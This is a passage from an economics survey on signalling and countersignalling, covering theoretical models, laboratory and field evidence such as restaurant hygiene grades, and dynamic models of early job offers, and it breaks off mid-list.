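Extra information can leave the order of signals intact. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) starts from a theorem about two people who disagree. Suppose Anne rates a worker lower than Bob does, and both know this. Under standard conditions on their beliefs and on the evidence, Anne expects new evidence to bring Bob's average estimate closer to hers, and better evidence to bring it closer still. Bob expects the same of Anne's estimate.

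A worker who exaggerates her ability is in Anne's position, because she expects an interview to correct part of the employer's overestimate. Suppose the employer's final estimate puts a weight of α on the interview and 1 − α on what her education suggests. Pretending to be one unit better then raises her expected wage by only 1 − α. In the earlier example with continuous types, every worker spent half her wage on education. With the interview she spends (1 − α)/2 of it, so if α = 0.4 the share falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Better workers still acquire more education, because the interview reduces the gain from exaggerating by the same fraction for everyone. Kartik and colleagues prove that, in their model, better extra information lowers every type's signalling cost in the Riley outcome and leaves every type better off.

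They get this result by assuming that better workers have a large enough cost advantage. If t is the probability that a worker is productive, the marginal cost of signalling must fall at a proportional rate of at least 1/(1 − t) as t rises. This condition is demanding when t is near 1. If e units of education cost e/t, as in Spence's examples, it would hold only for t up to one half. Daley and Green study the opposite case, in which the cost advantage is small enough that indifference curves can cross twice. So whether references reduce signalling or reverse it among the best workers depends on how much more cheaply those workers can signal. Kartik and colleagues also show that better information can increase signalling if the sender's payoff is not proportional to the receiver's estimate, or if better evidence does not consistently point to better types.

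Their theorem also implies that when workers can pay to take a test, fewer take it as it becomes more accurate. Suppose types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the test costs 0.2. If it reveals nothing, everyone takes it, because employers would assume the worst about anyone who did not. If it reveals quality perfectly, only types above 0.4 take it. The weakest worker who takes the test is grouped with better ones, so she expects an accurate result to lower the employer's opinion of her. Unlike in Chung and Eső's model, the best workers always take the test if anyone does, because the only alternative is no test at all and a worker learns nothing she can use from the result.

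### Signalling over time

In all these models, the best types signal at least as much as the lowest types. *Good signals gone bad* (Heinsalu, 2017) finds equilibria in which the best types signal strictly less than the lowest. These equilibria arise when people signal repeatedly, even with only two types and no extra information.

His example is a politician who is either honest or corrupt. Honest politicians find it easier to obey the law in everyday life, and obeying it makes scandals rarer. Voters see scandals but not the effort to avoid them. Early in a career, the corrupt politician makes an effort and the honest one makes none. If no scandal occurs for long enough, voters stop paying attention and both can relax. An early scandal improves the politician's reputation, because the honest type was more likely to have one. But it also brings scrutiny, under which only the honest type finds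 it worthwhile to avoid further scandals. The corrupt politician works hard at the start to avoid this scrutiny because it would probably expose him, whereas an honest politician has less to fear from it.

Heinsalu mentions that Bill Clinton's approval rating rose within days from 63 to 73 per cent during his impeachment in December 1998. This illustrates how a scandal might help a politician, but it hardly tests the model, because voters may have objected to the impeachment.

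A version without noise is easier to check. A politician is equally likely to be honest or corrupt, and in each period he receives a benefit equal to the probability voters assign to his being honest. Each unit of effort reduces his payoff by 1 if he is honest and by 2 if he is corrupt. Each period counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before.

1. In the first period the corrupt type makes an effort of ½. The honest type does the same with probability 1/3 and otherwise makes no effort.
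2. After an effort of ½, voters think the politician honest with probability ¼, and nobody makes any further effort. This is worth 2.5 before costs, so the honest type is left with 2 and the corrupt type with 1.5.
3. After no effort, voters think the politician honest, but he must then make an effort of 8/9 in every later period or lose his reputation for good. (The paper prints 9/10, but only 8/9 leaves the honest type indifferent.) For the honest type this path is also worth 2. The corrupt type would enjoy one good period, worth 1, and then give up.

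The corrupt type therefore prefers to make the early effort, while the honest type is indifferent. On average, the corrupt type exerts three times as much effort in the first period as the honest type.

This version depends on voters harshly judging anyone who deviates. In the main model, scandals can happen at any time, so Bayes' rule determines voters' beliefs after every history, and the pattern holds without assuming such harsh judgments. As in the model of Feltovich and colleagues, however, there are other equilibria. In one, neither type ever makes an effort and voters learn nothing. In the version without noise, each type then receives 5, more than twice what the honest type gets when the two types behave differently.

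## Do people countersignal? A laboratory experiment and restaurant hygiene grades

Countersignalling is difficult because a high type has to predict both what medium types will do and how employers will interpret her silence. Researchers have looked for countersignalling in the laboratory, where they can control the extra information, and in markets where sellers choose whether to publicise good news about themselves.

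### An experiment with students

Feltovich and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Pittsburgh in 1995, mostly with undergraduates. Each of the eight sessions had 16 participants and normally 12 rounds. In each round a participant drew a slip of paper that told her whether she was a high, medium or low type. She chose a good or bad grade as her signal, then broke a seal on the slip to see whether she had passed a test, which provided the extra information. Her salary was the average productivity of everyone who had the same grade and test result in that round, and she paid the cost of a good grade out of it.

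| Type | Number per round | Productivity | Cost of a good grade | Chance of passing an informative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 900 | −25 | 100% |
| Medium | 8 | 700 | 25 | 50% |
| Low | 4 | 400 | 350 | 0% |

Four sessions used this informative test. In the other four, every type had a 50 per cent chance of passing, so the result was unrelated to type. Each version has only one equilibrium. High and medium types both choose good grades when the test is uninformative, but only medium types do when it is informative.

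The costs make this a hard test for the theory. A good grade earns a high type a bonus of 25, so she would choose one if everyone knew her type, and she gives up the bonus if she chooses a bad grade. If good grades had been free for high types, those who chose bad grades might just have been indifferent, and if good grades had been costly, they might just have been saving money. The words "good grade" and "bad grade" also encourage participants to signal.

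The table below gives the share of each type who chose a good grade.

| Type | Informative test, rounds 1–3 | Informative test, rounds 10–12 | Uninformative test, rounds 1–3 | Uninformative test, rounds 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 56% | 98% | 95% |
| Medium | 80% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| Low | 13% | 4% | 25% | 23% |

Nearly all high types signalled at first. By the last three rounds, only 56 per cent did so where the theory predicted countersignalling, compared with 95 per cent where it did not. The difference is statistically significant, and the extra information probably caused it, since the treatments differed only in whether the test was informative. But participants were still far from the equilibrium in the final round, when 7 of the 16 high types signalled although the theory predicted that none would.

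The evidence from comparing high and medium types within the informative treatment is weaker. High types signalled less than medium types in the late rounds, as the theory predicts, but the difference is not significant when Feltovich and colleagues compare whole sessions. Behaviour also varied widely across the four sessions. Over all rounds, high types chose good grades 58 per cent of the time in one session and 96 per cent in another, where they rarely countersignalled.

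One reason may be that medium types had little incentive to play their part. If everyone else followed the equilibrium, a medium type could expect 675 from a good grade and 660 from a bad one. The difference was worth 15 cents, and only if the experimenters happened to draw that round for payment. With the uninformative test, the figures were 742 and 500. This probably explains why medium types signalled less often with the informative test, although the theory predicts no difference. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

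This weakened high types' incentive to countersignal. When the other three high types chose good grades, the fourth could gain from a bad grade only if at least seven of the eight medium types were signalling, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds. Once one high type had switched, the others had more reason to follow, which may be why the sessions diverged.

A computer played the employers and paid each group its true average productivity. The experimenters posted the salaries after every round, so participants could see how much a bad grade and a pass were worth. The experiment therefore shows that some senders learn to countersignal when receivers automatically draw the right conclusion from a bad grade, which real employers may not do.

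Szekely and Gambetta (2020), in *Does information about toughness decrease fighting?*, call the results of the only two earlier experiments on countersignalling ambiguous. In their own experiment, at the University of Bologna, people played the receivers. Male participants sat against a wall with their knees bent for as long as they could bear it. In the first attempt, they earned money for each second they lasted, and their times gave them a grade for toughness. The second attempt was unpaid and served as a signal.

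In one treatment, receivers saw the signal and a noisy version of the first grade, in which middling grades turned at random into top or bottom ones. They then decided whether to challenge the sender for his money. They challenged less often when either the grade or the signal was higher, so they used both. On average, though, they took a stronger signal as a sign of greater toughness. Countersignalling works only if receivers think more highly of a sender with a weak signal and a good report than of one with a middling signal.

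### Restaurants that decline an A

The most detailed evidence from a real market comes from *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016), which studies restaurant hygiene grades in Maricopa County, Arizona. Since October 2011, inspectors have arrived unannounced and asked the manager, before starting, whether the county may post a letter grade from A to D on its website. If the manager declines, the website shows "not participating" instead. Either way, it lists the violations and provides the chart for converting them into a grade, so diners and researchers can work out the grade with one more click and some arithmetic.

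Standard theories of disclosure predict that if publishing a grade is free and nobody can lie, the best restaurants in such a market will publish. Diners then think less of the rest, so the best of those publish too, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unravelling. If publishing has a cost, the theories predict that only restaurants above a certain quality will do it. In both cases, better restaurants are at least as likely to publish as worse ones.

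Only 58 per cent of inspections led to a posted grade, and about half of the rest would have earned an A. The next table gives the share of restaurants that agreed to disclosure, based on the latest inspection of each of 19,719 establishments.

| Inspection result | Share disclosing |
|---|---|
| A, no violations | 60% |
| A, one to three minor violations | 67% |
| B, better half | 47% |
| B, worse half | 42% |
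| C or D, better half | 30% |
| C or D, worse half | 23% |

Restaurants disclose their grades less often as their results get worse, except at the very top. Bederson and colleagues explain the exception by countersignalling. Spotless restaurants and those with a few minor faults both get an A. Spotless restaurants correspond to high types, other A restaurants to medium types and the better B restaurants to low types, while Yelp reviews replace the reference. A spotless restaurant can count on good reviews. Another A restaurant might get reviews much like those of a B restaurant, so it gains more from showing its A.

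The authors tested several other explanations. One is that cautious managers decline because they have to decide before the inspection, which might go badly. But restaurants with more variable records were no less likely to agree, after controlling for their average record. The exception also appears, at two percentage points, when the authors sort restaurants by the previous inspection, whose result the manager already knew. Another explanation is that managers worry that posting an A now would make a later refusal look suspicious. But restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were 41 percentage points more likely than others to post again.

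Diners may also have lost interest after the first news reports. Restaurants inspected in the first three months remained more likely to disclose, but after controlling for this, a 5-point gap remains between spotless and other A restaurants. Also controlling for nearby competitors reduces the gap to just under 3 points.

It is harder to rule out that diners already know which restaurants are good, so that the best have nothing to gain from a grade, but the Yelp data help. Among restaurants not on Yelp, the estimated likelihood of disclosure is identical for spotless and other A restaurants. Among those on Yelp, spotless restaurants were between 11 and 12 percentage points less likely to disclose than other A restaurants, and among popular ones, with more than 60 reviews, the gap was about 30 points. Popularity went with less disclosure by spotless restaurants but slightly more by other A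 restaurants, whereas it should go with less disclosure by both groups if popular restaurants simply had nothing to gain from a grade. There was no such reversal among B restaurants.

This is good evidence that reviews matter in roughly the way the theory requires. However, the theory needs extra information that the sender cannot foresee, whereas a restaurant can read its existing reviews. Bederson and colleagues have future reviews in mind, but their Yelp data are a single snapshot from 2014 and cannot separate future reviews from existing ones. Most spotless restaurants also disclosed, and did so more often than any group of B restaurants, whereas high and low types both stay silent in the simple countersignalling equilibrium. Bederson and colleagues describe the pattern as a mixture of signalling and countersignalling.

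It is also unclear how many diners noticed. A research assistant checked 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood and found that 21 had agreed to online grades but only seven, all with an A, displayed the card on the premises. The study also does not measure what diners thought of restaurants that declined. Bederson and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) in which receivers paid too little attention to what silence meant, even in a simpler game without countersignalling, so a restaurant that declines to disclose an A may be relying on an inference that its customers do not make.

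### Business schools and economics professors

Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, found a much larger reversal among 240 American MBA programmes. In spring 2012 they searched the main pages of each school's website for any mention of a ranking. About 9 per cent of the top ten schools in the U.S. News & World Report ranking mentioned one. The share rose to 40 per cent for schools ranked 11 to 25 and 88 per cent for those ranked 26 to 50, then fell to about two-thirds among the lowest-ranked and unranked schools. Nearly all the schools were accredited, but none of the top ten mentioned it, while 78 per cent of unranked schools did.

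Adding a line to a website costs almost nothing, so cost probably doesn't explain why the top schools leave out their rank. More plausibly, they are indifferent, because applicants know that Stanford has a good business school before they open its website. Luca and Smith reply that, according to earlier research, rankings affect applications even to the top schools. But applicants can read the rankings in the magazines that publish them, so that research doesn't show that a top school would gain or lose by repeating its rank.

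Business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were less likely to display a ranking, by about 3 percentage points for each doubling of mentions. This too fits both accounts, since fame could be the extra information that makes countersignalling possible or make a ranking redundant.

Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) describes research suggesting that prospective students can regard a school's absence from a ranking as neutral, and that a lower-status programme may benefit from avoiding scrutiny. Such a school stays out of the ranking to hide its faults, unlike a countersignaller, who wants people to notice her confidence.

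In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To studied whether economists with doctorates call themselves "Dr" or "Professor". They collected voicemail greetings and course syllabi from 26 departments in one American state.

| | Universities with doctoral programmes | Other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Title in voicemail greeting | 6 of 128 | 33 of 121 |
| Title on syllabus | 1 of 124 | 29 of 70 |

A title costs nothing to use, and some professors went out of their way to avoid one by writing "instructor" on the syllabus.

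A numerical example from the paper shows how a free title could do harm. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that anyone above 0.4 has the title, and that a listener has heard good things about a person of quality q with probability q. If nobody uses the title, the listener's estimate is 2/3 after a good report and 1/3 after a bad one, so a person of quality q expects

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3.

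Someone who only just qualifies for the title expects a rating of about 0.47 without using it, and better-qualified people expect more. If listeners assume that anyone who uses the title only just qualifies, they rate her at 0.4, so nobody wants to use it. The assumption is reasonable because people who only just qualify have the least to lose by using the title.

If low quality is common and high quality rare, listeners start with a lower opinion. With one such distribution in the paper, someone who just qualifies for the title expects a rating of only 0.35 without it. She would use the title even if listeners then rated her at 0.4, so universal modesty breaks down and everyone with the title uses it. This fits the difference between universities, since professors at prestigious universities start with a better reputation.

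The data do not show, however, whether the better economists within a department are the ones who drop their titles. The difference between universities could also arise from local custom, or because students at more prestigious universities assume that their teachers have doctorates.

If the model is right, compulsory disclosure can help people who have good news. If a county posted every restaurant's hygiene grade, customers would not suspect A restaurants of being too eager to show theirs.

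### Telling countersignalling from other kinds of silence

People may also avoid a signal because of what their peers would think. Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen (2018), in *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?*, offered students at three Los Angeles high schools free preparation for the SAT, an American university entrance test. They told some students that classmates might learn who had signed up, and others that the decision would stay private. In all three schools, fewer students signed up when classmates might find out.

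The experiment included a lottery to find out why. Students who signed up had either a high or a low probability of winning the package, and in the public version classmates would also see a winner's score on a diagnostic test. If classmates look down on effort, signing up hurts a student's standing whether or not she wins, so she should be more willing to do it when her chance of winning is high. If she fears that classmates will think her unintelligent, the risk comes from winning, which reveals her score, so she should be less willing to sign up when her chance is high.

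At the lower-achieving school, more students signed up publicly when the chance was high, which suggests they wanted to hide effort. At the two higher-achieving schools, fewer did so when the chance was high, which suggests they wanted to hide low ability. The chance made no difference to private decisions at any school.

Neither motive is countersignalling, although someone who saw only that students were turning down help might mistake either for it. At the higher-achieving schools, the fall came mainly from students with lower grades, whereas countersignalling would make the best students hold back. The motive is also unclear in one of Feltovich and colleagues' everyday examples, in which the best students leave easy questions to others. These students may be showing the teacher that they are confident, or they may not want classmates to see them trying.

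Changing who can see the signal would separate these two motives. If employers could see that a student had taken a course but her classmates could not, a student who was hiding effort would take it, while a countersignaller would still decline. Researchers could separate countersignalling from indifference and a wish to save effort by paying for the signal, as the Pittsburgh experiment did. A small payment that covered the trouble of posting a grade should persuade a restaurant that was indifferent or saving effort, but not one that expected to look worse by posting it.

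Finer grades offer a similar test. In the model of *False Modesty*, everyone discloses if the grades are fine enough. If Maricopa County introduced an A+ for spotless restaurants, those that now countersignal should start to disclose their grades. Restaurants that don't disclose because their customers already know how good they are would have no new reason to do so.

The field studies do not directly measure what receivers think. An experimenter could show employers otherwise identical applications and randomly vary whether the applicant mentions good school grades and whether her reference is good. Under countersignalling, as in the earlier interview example with noisy references, mentioning the grades should help an applicant with a bad reference and hurt one with a good reference. If the best applicants keep quiet only because employers already know enough about them, mentioning the grades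 should not change how employers rate them.

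## Job offers made before graduation

If employers can hire students midway through a course, able workers may be unable to prove their ability by staying in school unless they can commit to staying. Andrew Weiss pointed out this problem with Spence's model in 1983, and Admati and Perry raised it again in a footnote to *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987).

### The commitment objection

Suppose one unit of education in the two-type example takes four years. In the Riley outcome, high types study for four years and low types never enrol, so every employer knows on the first day of term that all the students are high types. A student who stays to the end will earn 2 and pay 0.5 in education costs, leaving her with 1.5. An employer who offers her 1.9 on the first day makes her better off and earns a profit of 0.1, and competition soon pushes the offer up to 2.

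But if one day at school is enough to earn 2, low types will enrol for a day too, since it costs them less than 0.001 and nearly doubles their income. A day at school then no longer distinguishes high types from low types. In Admati and Perry's words, employers would make high offers "before enough time has elapsed to present an effective screen".

This argument does not depend on p, the share of low types, because it concerns people who have already enrolled. At p = 0.6, high types prefer the Riley outcome, which gives them 1.5, to pooling without education, which gives them 1.4. Before enrolling, they would be willing to promise to turn down every offer for four years, but a high type offered 1.9 on the first day would break that promise.

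At p = 0.4, an employer could also break the Riley outcome by making offers before school begins. The average worker produces 1.6, so the employer could offer everyone 1.55 and still make a profit, and both types would get more than they do in the Riley outcome.

Starkov (2020) argues in *Only Time Will Tell* that employers who think only high types enrol cannot consistently think that dropouts are low types. This answers the reply that employers would take anyone who left, even after a day, for a low type, which would make high types finish and keep low types away.

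### When every employer can see the offers

Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, analysed the objection using the same two types and found that schooling can survive if offers are public. In their simplest version, employers can make offers at any time. Employers offer a wage of 1 before school begins, make no serious offer for the next four years, and then offer 2. If any employer approaches a student early, all of them immediately offer 2.

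The student now refuses an early offer of 1.9 because she can get 2 a moment later. Employers know she is a high type, but none of them can profit from knowing it.

The offer of 1.55 before school begins fails too. In this equilibrium, the length of the wait depends on the best offer the worker has refused. If she refuses w at the start, employers offer her 2 after 2 − w units of time. Refusing 1 means waiting one unit, or four years, while refusing 1.55 means waiting 0.45 units. A low type who refused 1.55 would get 2 − 0.45 = 1.55, no more than the offer, so she accepts. A high type would get 2 − 0.225 = 1.775, so she refuses. The employer hires only low types and loses 0.55 on each.

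Publicly refusing a good offer is therefore itself a signal. A high type cannot commit to refusing early offers, but she doesn't need to, because she is better off refusing them.

This equilibrium looks rather like a cartel, and Nöldeke and van Damme wanted to know whether it depends on strange beliefs. They divided time into periods of length Δ and capped the length of schooling. At the start of each period, two employers make public offers, and the worker either accepts one or stays at school for another period.

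This game has many equilibria. In one, employers draw no conclusions from a refusal and hire everyone at the average wage before school begins. In another, they pay less than the average and keep a profit. An employer doesn't gain by offering slightly more, because its rival would offer more still in the next period. High types would wait for that offer, leaving the first employer with only low types. In a third equilibrium, the types separate after a single period, because employers pay educated workers so little that low types don't enrol. The Intuitive Criterion eliminates none of these.

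Nöldeke and van Damme therefore use a stricter refinement from Kohlberg and Mertens (1986). If employers expect everyone to accept an offer and someone refuses it, they must conclude that she is a high type. As with D1, the reason is that another period at school costs a high type half as much as it costs a low type.

This belief leads back to schooling in four steps.

1. A high type refuses anything below 2 − Δ/2. If she were willing to accept less, low types would certainly accept too, and employers would take anyone who refused for a high type. They would pay her 2 in the next period, and after the cost of that period she would have 2 − Δ/2.
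2. Employers cannot afford to pay everyone 2 − Δ/2 before school begins, because the average worker produces only 2 − p. (This holds as long as p is greater than Δ/2.) High types therefore enrol.
3. Low types cannot all accept 1, because everyone at school would then be a high type and the next offer would be 2. They cannot all enrol either, because they would be paying for a period of school that taught employers nothing. Most of them accept 1, and just enough enrol to make up a share Δ/2 of the students.
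4. The average student then produces 2 − Δ/2, which is also the least a high type will accept, so employers gain nothing by hiring students early. They make this offer after 1 − Δ/2 units of time on average, which leaves low types indifferent between enrolling and accepting 1 at the start.

The table shows how the outcome changes as offers become more frequent.

| Time between offers | Low types who enrol, p = 0.4 | Low types who enrol, p = 0.6 | Wage after school | Average time at school | High type's payoff |
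|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 9.5% | 1.875 | 3.5 years | 1.438 |
| One month | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.990 | 3.96 years | 1.495 |
| One day | 0.05% | 0.02% | 1.9997 | 4 years | 1.4998 |

Admati and Perry were right that the types cannot separate completely. But the outcome approaches the Riley outcome as the time between offers shrinks, which also removes what little commitment the worker has. If there is a third type who produces 3 and whose education costs 1/3 per unit, middle types leave after about one unit of education and high types after about three, as in Spence's model.

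The theory determines only the average time at school. In one of Nöldeke and van Damme's examples, employers raise their offer after three years with a probability of about two-thirds, and otherwise after six. The length can vary because each extra year is equally burdensome for a high type. If later years were more burdensome than earlier ones, the length would be predictable. The result also requires an upper limit on schooling, even a distant one, because without one employers could collude indefinitely to underpay workers they knew to be able.

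The weakest point is the refinement, which is as open to the Stiglitz critique as the refinements used for Spence's model. At p = 0.4, it rules out immediate hiring at a wage of 1.6, although every worker would prefer that to the Riley outcome.

### When offers are secret

In Nöldeke and van Damme's model, each employer knows every offer that the worker has refused. Nöldeke and van Damme did not know what would happen if employers knew only about their own offers. Swinkels (1999) studied this case in *Education Signalling with Preemptive Offers*. When offers are private, a worker cannot use one employer's offer to get a better one from another. If education is unproductive and the time between offers is short, the only equilibrium outcome is that employers hire everyone at the average wage before school begins.

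Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Dynamic signaling and market breakdown*, describe how Swinkels made the problem manageable by having two new employers arrive in each period, make their offers and leave for good if the worker refuses. If the same employers stayed and kept their offers secret, each would form its own beliefs about the worker, and the game would become very hard to solve.

The two-type example shows why schooling disappears. Suppose some people did go to school, and employers hired the last of them at time T for a wage of m, the average output of those still in school. Consider the period just before T.

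1. A low type who waits until T gets m − Δ, so she will not leave for less. But an employer who attracts only low types can pay them no more than 1. Since low types are always the keener to leave, the average output of those at school cannot have fallen below 2 − p. If Δ is less than 1 − p, then m − Δ is more than 1, and no low type leaves on her own.
2. The same people are therefore at school in this period as at T, and they produce m on average. A high type who waits gets m − Δ/2. An employer who secretly offers slightly more than this hires everyone at a profit, and competition raises the wage to m.
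3. Everyone therefore leaves before T, which contradicts the assumption that some stayed until then. The same reasoning applies to every date after the start, so employers hire everyone before school begins.

Secrecy matters in the second step because a high type would refuse a public offer in order to impress other employers. If the offer is secret, they never learn of her refusal, so she compares the offer only with what she would have received anyway.

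Secrecy also changes what employers conclude when they meet someone who should already have a job. Suppose p = 0.6 and a worker refuses the average wage of 1.4. If employers saw the refusal and took her for a high type, they would offer her 2 in the next period. Everyone would then refuse 1.4, and workers would no longer be hired immediately. If offers are secret, later employers cannot tell whether she refused 1.4 or received only a poor offer that either type would have refused, so they have no particular reason to think better of her.

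A student who has turned down a generous offer would like other employers to know. Her situation is closer to the one Nöldeke and van Damme describe if she can show them a letter, and closer to Swinkels's model if the offer was oral and she had to answer on the spot.

Swinkels also considers education that raises productivity. In the standard model, able workers then study too long in order to separate themselves. With secret early offers, able workers study too little, while less able workers study too long because staying at school lets some of them pool with abler students.

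To see why, suppose that 60 per cent of the students in a class are low types. Another year would raise a high type's output by 0.2 at a cost to her of 0.125, so she would stay if employers knew her type. It would raise a low type's output by only 0.05 at a cost of 0.25. If the same students remain together for the year, the wage rises by the average gain:

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The gain from staying for the year is less than the year costs the high type, so she leaves. The low types were supposed to leave earlier, but if they had left on their own, they would have earned less than the shared wage.

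### Separation by gradual dropout

Starkov asks how much signalling is possible when the sender cannot commit and employers' beliefs are consistent in the sense described earlier. In his general model, the sender chooses an action in each of many short periods. Once the receiver has ruled out a type, the receiver never considers it possible again. The receiver's response also depends only on current beliefs, and this second restriction excludes the delayed offers in Nöldeke and van Damme's equilibrium.

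Starkov proves that costly signalling can then happen only through attrition. Every type takes the same costly action, such as staying at school, except that the weakest type sometimes gives up and so reveals that she is the weakest. A student who stays longer is therefore more likely to be able, but employers can never be certain that she is.

The proof builds on the commitment objection. If the last low types all left on one day, anyone who stayed until the next would have permanently shown that she was not a low type, so the low types would stay the extra day. For the same reason, middle types cannot set themselves apart while low types remain. If only middle types chose an action, it would permanently rule out the low type, so a low type would copy it briefly and keep the benefit.

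With two types, employers can therefore become almost certain in the long run that a persistent student is able. With three or more, they learn only how likely she is to be the lowest type, and never distinguish between the others. If types form a continuum, employers may again learn everything, because the weakest remaining type can leave at each moment without a jump in the reputation of those who stay. The number of types changes the result here, although modellers usually choose it for convenience.

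Starkov's theorem describes the form signalling must take if it occurs, but does not guarantee that it occurs or determine how quickly weak types give up. In Swinkels's model there is no signalling, because secret offers lead all students to leave school at once.

Dilmé and Li (2012), in *Dynamic Education Signaling with Dropout*, give an example in which gradual dropout does occur. Offers are private, but employers can make them only to people who have left school. In each period, a student may also have to leave for reasons unrelated to her ability, such as running out of money. Dilmé and Li cite evidence that only about half of those who begin a first degree in the United States finish it, and a survey in which 71 per cent of dropouts said they had needed to work.

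Some high types have to leave early, so employers cannot assume that every early leaver is a low type. Low types can therefore pool with these high types by leaving early. They leave gradually, at a rate that makes the wage rise each period by exactly what staying for that period costs them. If they all left at once, the next people to leave would all be high types and would earn much more, so a low type would gain by waiting. High types stay until the end unless they have to leave.

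The table below applies the model to the two-type example with p = 0.6. Students decide once a year, and at each decision, including the first, one in five of those remaining has to take a job.

| Years at school | Wage on leaving | Share of low types | Share of high types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 75.6% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 1.65 | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3.8% | 51.2% |

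A year at school costs a low type 0.25 and raises her wage by 0.25, so she is indifferent between leaving and staying. A year costs a high type only 0.125, so she stays for three years if she can. A fourth year would raise her wage by at most 0.10, less than the 0.125 it would cost her.

In this model, schooling also disappears as low types become rare, without a refinement. Suppose only 1 per cent of workers are low types. Even if all of them took jobs at the start, the high types who had to do the same would keep the wage there at about 1.95. A year at school could then add at most 0.05, so nobody enrols. The model therefore avoids the abrupt change that occurs in the standard model when the last low types disappear, which Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite had criticised.

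Other equilibria with less schooling usually exist. When decisions are frequent, D1 selects equilibria with close to the longest possible schooling, and this maximum approaches four years as the risk of having to leave falls towards zero. The results still hold if able students are slightly less likely than others to have to leave. If able students never have to leave, employers can again treat early leavers as low types, and the model behaves much like the standard one. With more than two types, each additional year of school raises the wage by less than the one before, because the people still deciding whether to leave find school less and less costly. Dilmé and Li note that several empirical studies also find diminishing returns to schooling.

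Their model differs from Swinkels's mainly in whether employers can make offers to people who are still at school. Secret offers end wasteful schooling only if employers can do this.

### Who gains from early hiring

The next table compares the three outcomes. It uses the limit of very frequent offers for the first two and yearly decisions for the third. Employers break even in all three.

| Outcome | Low type, p = 0.4 | High type, p = 0.4 | Surplus lost per worker, p = 0.4 | Low type, p = 0.6 | High type, p = 0.6 | Surplus lost per worker, p = 0.6 |
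|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public offers (Nöldeke and van Damme) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Secret offers to students (Swinkels) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Offers only after leaving, some forced to leave (Dilmé and Li) | 1.29 | 1.51 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 0.15 |

Low types always do better with secret early offers than with public ones. High types gain 0.1 from secrecy at p = 0.4 and lose 0.1 at p = 0.6. Total surplus rises in both cases because the same workers do the same work and nobody pays for schooling.

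At p = 0.6, high types would therefore support a rule against recruiting students. Nöldeke and van Damme find that the outcome is again close to the Riley outcome if employers can bid only for people who have left school, so the rule could benefit high types. At p = 0.4, the same rule would make every worker worse off.

This comparison assumes that employers have no use for the information schooling provides. Suppose instead that there is also a demanding job in which a high type produces 3.4 and a low type produces nothing. If schooling reveals workers' types, high types take this job. They now need 2.4 units of education to deter low types from imitating them, which costs them 1.2 and leaves them with 2.2.

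At p = 0.6, an employer who cannot tell workers apart does better to give them all the ordinary job, where they produce 1.4 on average, than the demanding one, where they would produce 1.36. With schooling, surplus per worker is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 1.48.

Early hiring saves 0.48 per worker in education costs but lowers output per worker by 0.56, because high-ability workers end up in the wrong job. Low-ability workers still gain 0.4 each, while high-ability workers lose 0.8 each.

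When 40 per cent of workers are low types (p = 0.4), employers who cannot tell workers apart would put them all in the demanding job, where they produce 2.04 on average. With schooling, surplus is only 1.72, so early hiring is better even though the low types cannot do the job. In this example, sorting workers by schooling raises total surplus only if more than about 55 per cent of them are low types. Even then, the gain from sorting would be smaller if employers could hire everyone early, watch them work and promote the able ones.

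## Waiting for a grade: trade stops before results are announced

In Swinkels's model, nobody stays at school when employers can make secret offers to students. Real students do stay, perhaps partly because they are waiting for their results. Kremer and Skrzypacz (2007) add a final grade to the model and find that it restores signalling. The grade can also lead employers to stop hiring as the results approach.

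### A grade on a known date

The model covers any seller who knows more than the buyers about what she is selling, such as a student selling her labour or an entrepreneur selling her company. As in Swinkels's model, new buyers make her secret offers in each of many short periods, and she cannot commit to waiting. Each time she refuses, she bears the cost of waiting another period. A public grade provides evidence of her type on a date everyone knows in advance, and competition then pushes the price up to her expected value. The grade could be an exam result, an earnings announcement, a credit rating or a regulator's decision on a new drug. Buyers who bid before that date cannot make the price depend on the grade.

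Suppose low types produce 1 and high types 2, half of the workers are of each type, and the grade is right 70 per cent of the time. Without a grade, employers would hire everyone immediately at 1.5. If everyone waits for the grade instead, employers pay 1.7 after a good grade and 1.3 after a bad one. A high type expects

0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 1.3 = 1.58,

and a low type expects 1.42. A high type will therefore turn down 1.5 if the whole wait costs her less than 0.08.

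Waiting can signal quality even if it costs both types the same, because they expect different grades. An entrepreneur who waits to sell her company loses interest on the sale price, and for a given price this loss is the same whether the company is good or bad. Single crossing fails in her case, but she can still signal by waiting.

There would still be no signalling if employers were sure that anyone who waited for the grade was a low type, because they would ignore the grade and nobody would wait. Kremer and Skrzypacz rule out this belief using Banks and Sobel's divine equilibrium, on the grounds that high types have the most to gain from waiting.

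The types cannot separate completely, though. In a separating equilibrium, the lowest type would have no reason to wait and would leave at the start. The next type would then have to wait only one period to distinguish herself, the one after that two periods, and so on. With short periods and a limited number of types, everyone would leave long before the grade. But the highest type would do better to wait for it.

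### Why hiring stops

On the day before the results, the workers still waiting are split evenly between the two types, and waiting one more day costs almost nothing. A worker's reservation price, the lowest offer she will accept, is therefore what she expects to earn after the grade. An employer has three options.

- An offer of 1.58 or more attracts both types. They are worth 1.5 on average, so the employer loses at least 0.08 per worker.
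- An offer between 1.42 and 1.58 attracts only low types, who are worth 1, so the employer loses at least 0.42.
- An offer below 1.42 attracts nobody.

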